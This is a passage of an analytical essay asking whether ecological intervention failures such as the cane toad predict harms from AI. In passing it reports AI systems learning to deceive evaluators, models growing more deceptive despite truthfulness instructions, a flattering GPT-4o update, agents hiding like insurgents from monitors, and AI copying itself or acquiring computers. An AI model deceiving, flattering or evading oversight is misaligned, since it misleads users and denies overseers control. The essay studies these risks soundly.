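In that respect, publishing weights is like releasing toads, but the files spread only when people copy them. Users also have to pay for the computers to run them, and many move on when a better model appears. With open weights, unlike with hosting, outside researchers can examine the model directly without asking for access, and a clinic that relies on a model can keep using it after the developer loses interest or withdraws it.

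A developer that is unsure about a model can host it first, watch what happens and publish the weights later, but it can't take the weights back once they are published. Waiting delays the benefits to researchers and users, just as years of regulatory review delay the benefits of a useful insect. But a few months of hosting can reveal problems that no evaluation covered, while the developer can still withdraw the model.

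## Is the argument from ecosystems to AI sound?

A company can withdraw a hosted AI model in a day, but nobody could withdraw the cane toad. With differences that large, it is reasonable to doubt that the history of toads and sparrows is evidence about AI at all. People who think it is usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Certain structural features explain why interventions in ecosystems failed. The parts of an ecosystem affect each other and change their behaviour when someone intervenes, so pushing one variable moves others that nobody was watching.
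2. Societies and markets have the same features.
3. AI optimizers pursue incomplete objectives in societies and markets, faster and at a larger scale than earlier interveners could.
4. So we should expect similar failures from AI.

The argument is useful for identifying where AI optimizers might cause trouble, but it is a poor guide to how much trouble to expect. Its conclusion can't be stronger than the ecological record supports, and most projects in the review of 111 conservation cases achieved at least some of what people wanted. So even if AI were exactly like biological control, we should expect some failures among many successes.

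### Who makes the argument

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt argued in 2023 that a neural network is itself a complex adaptive system, because its parts adapt to each other during training. On this view, the developer intervenes in the system by training it. If a developer trains a model first with error-prone evaluators and later with better ones, the model could learn to fool the first group and then gradually improve its deception, much as bacteria exposed to low doses of an antibiotic can evolve resistance. Steinhardt therefore recommends starting with good evaluators.

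In the 2025 textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks applies the ecosystem comparison to both the neural network and the society that uses it, and calls the combination "nested complexity". He uses the cane toad and China's sparrow campaign as warnings. He concludes that nobody can find every danger by theorizing, so developers should make small systems safe and scale them up cautiously. He also argues that people can't keep AI safe by approving each decision, because AI systems will probably act too fast for that.

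Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, focus mostly on how AI systems interact with the world. For example, algorithms that predict house prices can influence those prices, which then influence the next predictions. A small defect in a widely used model can also spread to the products that companies build on it. Kolt and colleagues draw their lessons more from pandemics and climate policy than from pest control. They want regulators to be able to act before the evidence is complete.

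Others compare AI to the introduced species. In *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone compare abandoned robots and other AI-controlled objects to the Burmese pythons that pet owners probably released into Florida's Everglades. In an essay about a trip to Australia, Sourbut warns against letting AI systems copy themselves, even semi-autonomously, without thinking very hard about the consequences, because the copying might be impossible to undo.

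### The network and the society

The ecological cases are much better evidence about releasing AI into a society than about training a network. A developer can save a copy of a network, change one thing and run it again thousands of times. Ecologists couldn't rerun Macquarie Island with the cats gone and the rabbit virus still working. A network's units also don't breed or have interests of their own. Steinhardt acknowledged that resistance to change and unplanned goals were not yet common in networks in 2023, though he expected them to appear. Researchers can test networks for both directly, so they have little need for evidence from ecosystems.

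The two levels do affect each other. A chat model learns from people's ratings, its answers influence what people believe and like, and their new ratings train the next model. But this loop exists because people respond to the model, so it still depends on what society is like.

The comparison with an invasive species depends on whether an AI system can multiply without help. Toads can, but an AI model runs only on computers that someone provides. If an AI system could reliably obtain those computers for itself, Sourbut's warning would fully apply, but we can't learn how likely that is from the history of Australian wildlife.

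Sourbut also says the toad passed a test of whether it would eat the beetles before it failed in the field, but there is no evidence that Queensland's sugar bureau ran such a test. The toad is therefore a better example of releasing something without testing it than of a failure that testing missed, such as an AI model passing its evaluations and then misbehaving.

### Did complexity cause the ecological failures?

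Complexity explains only some of the failures. Most of the unintended outcomes in the review of 111 cases were direct effects of the species people had added or removed. The toad's broad diet was easy to discover, and China's mass killing of sparrows went ahead after zoologists found insects in the birds' stomachs.

Interventions in complex systems also often succeed, including some that pursue one clear aim. The vedalia beetle worked in an ecosystem, and Hendrycks describes successes on a global scale. The World Health Organization began an intensive campaign against smallpox in 1967 and declared it eradicated in 1980. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer has started to recover.

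Antibiotics are a middle case because bacteria evolved resistance to them, as the theory predicts, but the drugs were still very worthwhile. By the estimates Hendrycks cites, antibiotics prevented around 150,000 deaths in the United States in 1952 and may have been saving 200,000 lives a year there in the early 2000s. By 2019, resistant bacteria were responsible for more than 35,000 American deaths a year.

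The first premise is therefore more accurate if we say that interventions failed when planners left out something important and nobody could, or would, stop them in time. Complexity makes it easier to leave things out, but so does political pressure. This version also applies more easily to AI, because the part about ignoring warnings doesn't depend on an app being like an ecosystem. A sugar bureau and a technology company both have targets to hit, and the people in them can ignore a warning for much the same reasons.

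### Are societies enough like ecosystems?

Researchers had a similar debate about banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Haldane and May (2011), in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, applied models of food webs and epidemics to the financial system. They pointed out that before the crisis, people designed new financial instruments to optimize the returns of individual institutions and paid essentially no attention to the stability of the whole system.

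*Nature* printed two responses alongside their paper. In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, the physicist Neil Johnson objected that a tiny change in such a model's assumptions can turn a stable result into an unstable one. Traders can also change whom they deal with almost instantly, which standard food-web models don't allow for. Johnson wanted rigorous tests against financial data before anyone based a policy on the comparison.

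The economist Thomas Lux defended the comparison between ecosystems and finance. He argued that systems with similar connections may behave similarly even if their parts are very different, and that bank regulators had looked only at individual banks, not at how one bank's failure could bring down others. He also wanted better data on how banks are connected. Haldane and May themselves called their models "deliberately oversimplified", according to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets*, and granted that ecosystems and finance differ in major ways.

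Johnson is right that a food web can't supply the numbers for a banking rule, but Lux's point doesn't depend on numbers from ecology. The comparison gave regulators a reason to look at the whole system, and they could then study real banks to see whether the danger was there.

Similarly, the best evidence that single-objective social policies can backfire comes from past social policies. In 1989 Mexico City barred each car from the roads on certain days, depending on the last digit of its license plate. Emissions fell at first but later rose above their original level. A study that Hendrycks cites found that people had bought extra cars, often older and dirtier ones, so they could drive every day. In 2012 Northern Ireland began subsidizing renewable heating to meet a green energy target. The subsidy was slightly higher than the price of wood pellets, and some businesses reportedly burned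 pellets to heat empty buildings.

These cases support the second premise better than the toad does. But Hendrycks chose them because they went wrong, so they don't show how often such policies fail.

Hendrycks also argues that every complex system is unique, so a solution that worked in one may not work in another. This also weakens the analogy, because a failure in one system is then weaker evidence that something similar will fail elsewhere. The analogy can still support general advice, such as measuring what the objective leaves out, but probably not a specific forecast, such as that AI agents will spread like toads.

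### Differences that make AI safer

The third premise is that AI optimizers pursue incomplete objectives at great speed and scale. This is fairly clearly true of social media feeds and pricing software. Whether it makes AI more dangerous than the ecological interventions depends on several other differences between the two.

First, developers can update software, although an update doesn't undo what the software has already done to people. Digital systems can also recover faster than any ecosystem. The Christian Science Monitor's *What can Mother Nature teach us about managing financial systems?* reports that on May 6, 2010, the share prices of some very large companies collapsed, a few to pennies, and returned to their earlier levels within half an hour.

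Second, companies can measure digital effects quickly. Queensland went 85 years without anyone measuring whether toads had helped the sugar growers, while an app can count clicks within seconds. But the effect a company can measure fastest is usually its own target, and it takes much longer to find out whether a feed has made people lonelier or more hostile. Fast measurement may even make things worse, since the company can improve its results on that target many times before anyone has data on the harm.

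Third, people can object, unlike animals in an ecosystem. Users can write to a newspaper, switch apps or vote for a new law, but only if they know that something is happening to them. German drivers could see the price of petrol, but not whether it was high because two neighbouring stations had both installed pricing software.

Fourth, an AI system may foresee side effects itself, which an introduced beetle cannot do. A language model that knows the history of the cane toad could warn a government against a similar release. This is a real advantage, but planners have often known about a risk and gone ahead, as the officials who released the thistle weevil did. The system also has to act on what it foresees, and El and Zou's models became more deceptive even when instructed to be truthful.

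Foresight can also work against people. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) draws lessons for AI from antibiotic resistance, such as keeping some more capable models in reserve to monitor the ones in wide use. But it notes that AI agents, unlike bacteria, can plan ahead, so it also suggests comparing them with insurgents, whose effectiveness depends partly on staying hidden in a larger population.

### Differences that make AI more dangerous

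People adapt strategically. Bass needed years to evolve in response to electrofishing, but a publisher can change its headlines within days of noticing what a feed rewards.

An AI system can also keep optimizing after its release, whereas the toad did its damage through fixed habits in new surroundings. A recommendation system keeps learning from what people choose, and an AI agent with a difficult task can keep trying new methods. Many chat models, however, stay the same between updates, and in those cases the company does the optimizing.

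The last difference is how quickly the harm can spread. Cane toads are still spreading after 90 years, so most of Australia had decades of warning, but a software update can reach hundreds of millions of people in a day. Being able to withdraw an update quickly may only just make up for this. If an update does a small harm to 500 million people every day and the developer withdraws it after four days, the total is 2 billion person-days of harm, as much as if it had affected about 550,000 people every day for ten years.

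This sum counts all days equally, but some may be more harmful than others. Four days of flattery probably do less than a hundredth of the harm that 400 days would, since most people won't make a big decision in any given week. But an agent can delete a database in seconds.

### A toad with an adjustable diet

Imagine that Queensland's sugar bureau could change what every toad ate overnight. This makes the toad more like hosted software.

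Some of the damage would be easy to stop. If toads were eating too many ants, the bureau could take ants off the list the next day. But somebody would first have to notice the problem, and the bureau would have to care about it. The bureau was responsible for sugar, and in 1936 it lobbied to overturn a ban on releasing more toads.

The worst damage would continue no matter what the toads ate, because monitor lizards died from eating the toads. The bureau controlled one feature of the toad, but the harm came from another. A developer could have the same problem if it can easily change a model's answers but the harm comes from people relying on the model too much.

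Being able to adjust an intervention wouldn't help if its objective was wrong. If China's planners had been able to adjust their methods every night, they might have just killed sparrows more efficiently. They needed to learn that sparrows were protecting the crops.

Being able to adjust the toads after release could also cause new trouble. The bureau would probably have released them with even less hesitation, knowing it could correct any mistake. A bad change would affect every toad in Australia at once. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was this kind of mistake, since it came from an update to a model that people were already using.

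### An AI optimizer that no one can switch off

Now imagine that a company releases an AI system that nobody can stop or alter for ten years.

Irreversibility makes other faults more harmful, but it doesn't cause harm by itself. If an AI system that can't be withdrawn only translates documents, not much goes wrong. Its translations become dated and people move to a better service. Similarly, nobody has needed to recall the vedalia beetle, though doing so would have been impossible after 1889.

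A feed that learned to maximize clicks for ten years would be much worse. Anything its objective left out could keep declining as long as the decline produced more clicks. Publishers would have ten years to learn what it rewarded, and other businesses would come to depend on it. A loss that showed up only in the fifth year would be just as hard to stop as one that showed up in the first week.

People would still have some protection that lizards lack, because they could delete the app and schools could ban it. The harm would therefore be greatest where people can't easily leave. A tenant, for example, can't avoid pricing software if every large landlord in the city uses it.

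No company is likely to release such a system on purpose. But an off switch is useful only if people are willing to use it, and a hospital that depended on an AI system might be as reluctant to turn it off as New Brunswick's timber industry was to give up spraying.

The two examples suggest that being able to change a system mostly prevents failures that people notice early and the system's owner wants to fix. It does much less to prevent harm that is slow, hard to attribute, or borne by people the owner doesn't answer to.

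### How much do slow institutions protect us?

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best case against expecting large failures. It argues that AI changes society only after companies build products and people reorganize their work around them. This took almost 40 years with electricity. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

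Slow adoption gives people time to discover problems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that an AI system will have to perform well on less important tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and a system that interprets its orders too literally would fail at that stage. After the 2010 stock market crash, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices move too far. Safety can also help a company succeed. Among companies developing self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did well, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its license and was due to shut down in 2025.

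This is a good reason to doubt that AI will damage hospitals or airlines the way toads damaged northern Australia. But one of the essay's examples shows that testing can fail. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, partly because it used information about whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals, which were already using it when the flaw was discovered.

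Systems can also become important without anyone deciding to give them an important job. Nobody had to approve a feed before it could influence politics. Each choice of which post to show was trivial, but the feed became important because it made billions of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that social media has gone differently from transport. Market pressure didn't make the platforms serve society well, and regulators were slow to act. They think one reason is that a crash is easy to blame on a car, while researchers still disagree about how feeds affect people. They expect some future uses of AI to be like transport and others to be like social media.

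The most useful way to limit the ecological argument is probably by the type of harm. The sparrow campaign is a poor guide where harm is sudden and easy to trace, because institutions should catch most of those failures early. It is a much better guide where harm is gradual and has several possible causes.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the case to suit a period of faster progress. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organizations change. They also say institutions need serious reform and resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. They are much more optimistic than most people who tell the story of the cane toad, but they give some of the same advice as ecologists.

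They also warn against slowing AI for its own sake, and give the example of people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Biologists make the same complaint about regulators who reject useful insects.

The remaining disagreement is about when to act. Kolt and colleagues argue that when a risk spreads exponentially, delay multiplies the harm, while the downsides of acting early often grow only at a steady rate. Suppose a harm grows in proportion to a product's use, and a government takes two years to respond. In that time, the harm doubles if use doubles every two years, but grows 256-fold if use doubles every three months. Acting on incomplete evidence makes much more sense in the second case.

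AI products fall at different points on that scale. Hospitals and factories have mostly been slow to change, but millions of people signed up for Meta's personal agent within weeks. Signing up for an agent is, however, much easier than reorganizing a factory.

Early rules can also backfire, because they too are interventions in a complex system. Paz (2025, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*) argues that companies will split up or rebrand AI systems to stay out of high-risk categories, which would move harm somewhere less visible while official compliance improves. The argument is theoretical, but drivers in Mexico City did something similar when they obeyed the license-plate rule by buying a second car.
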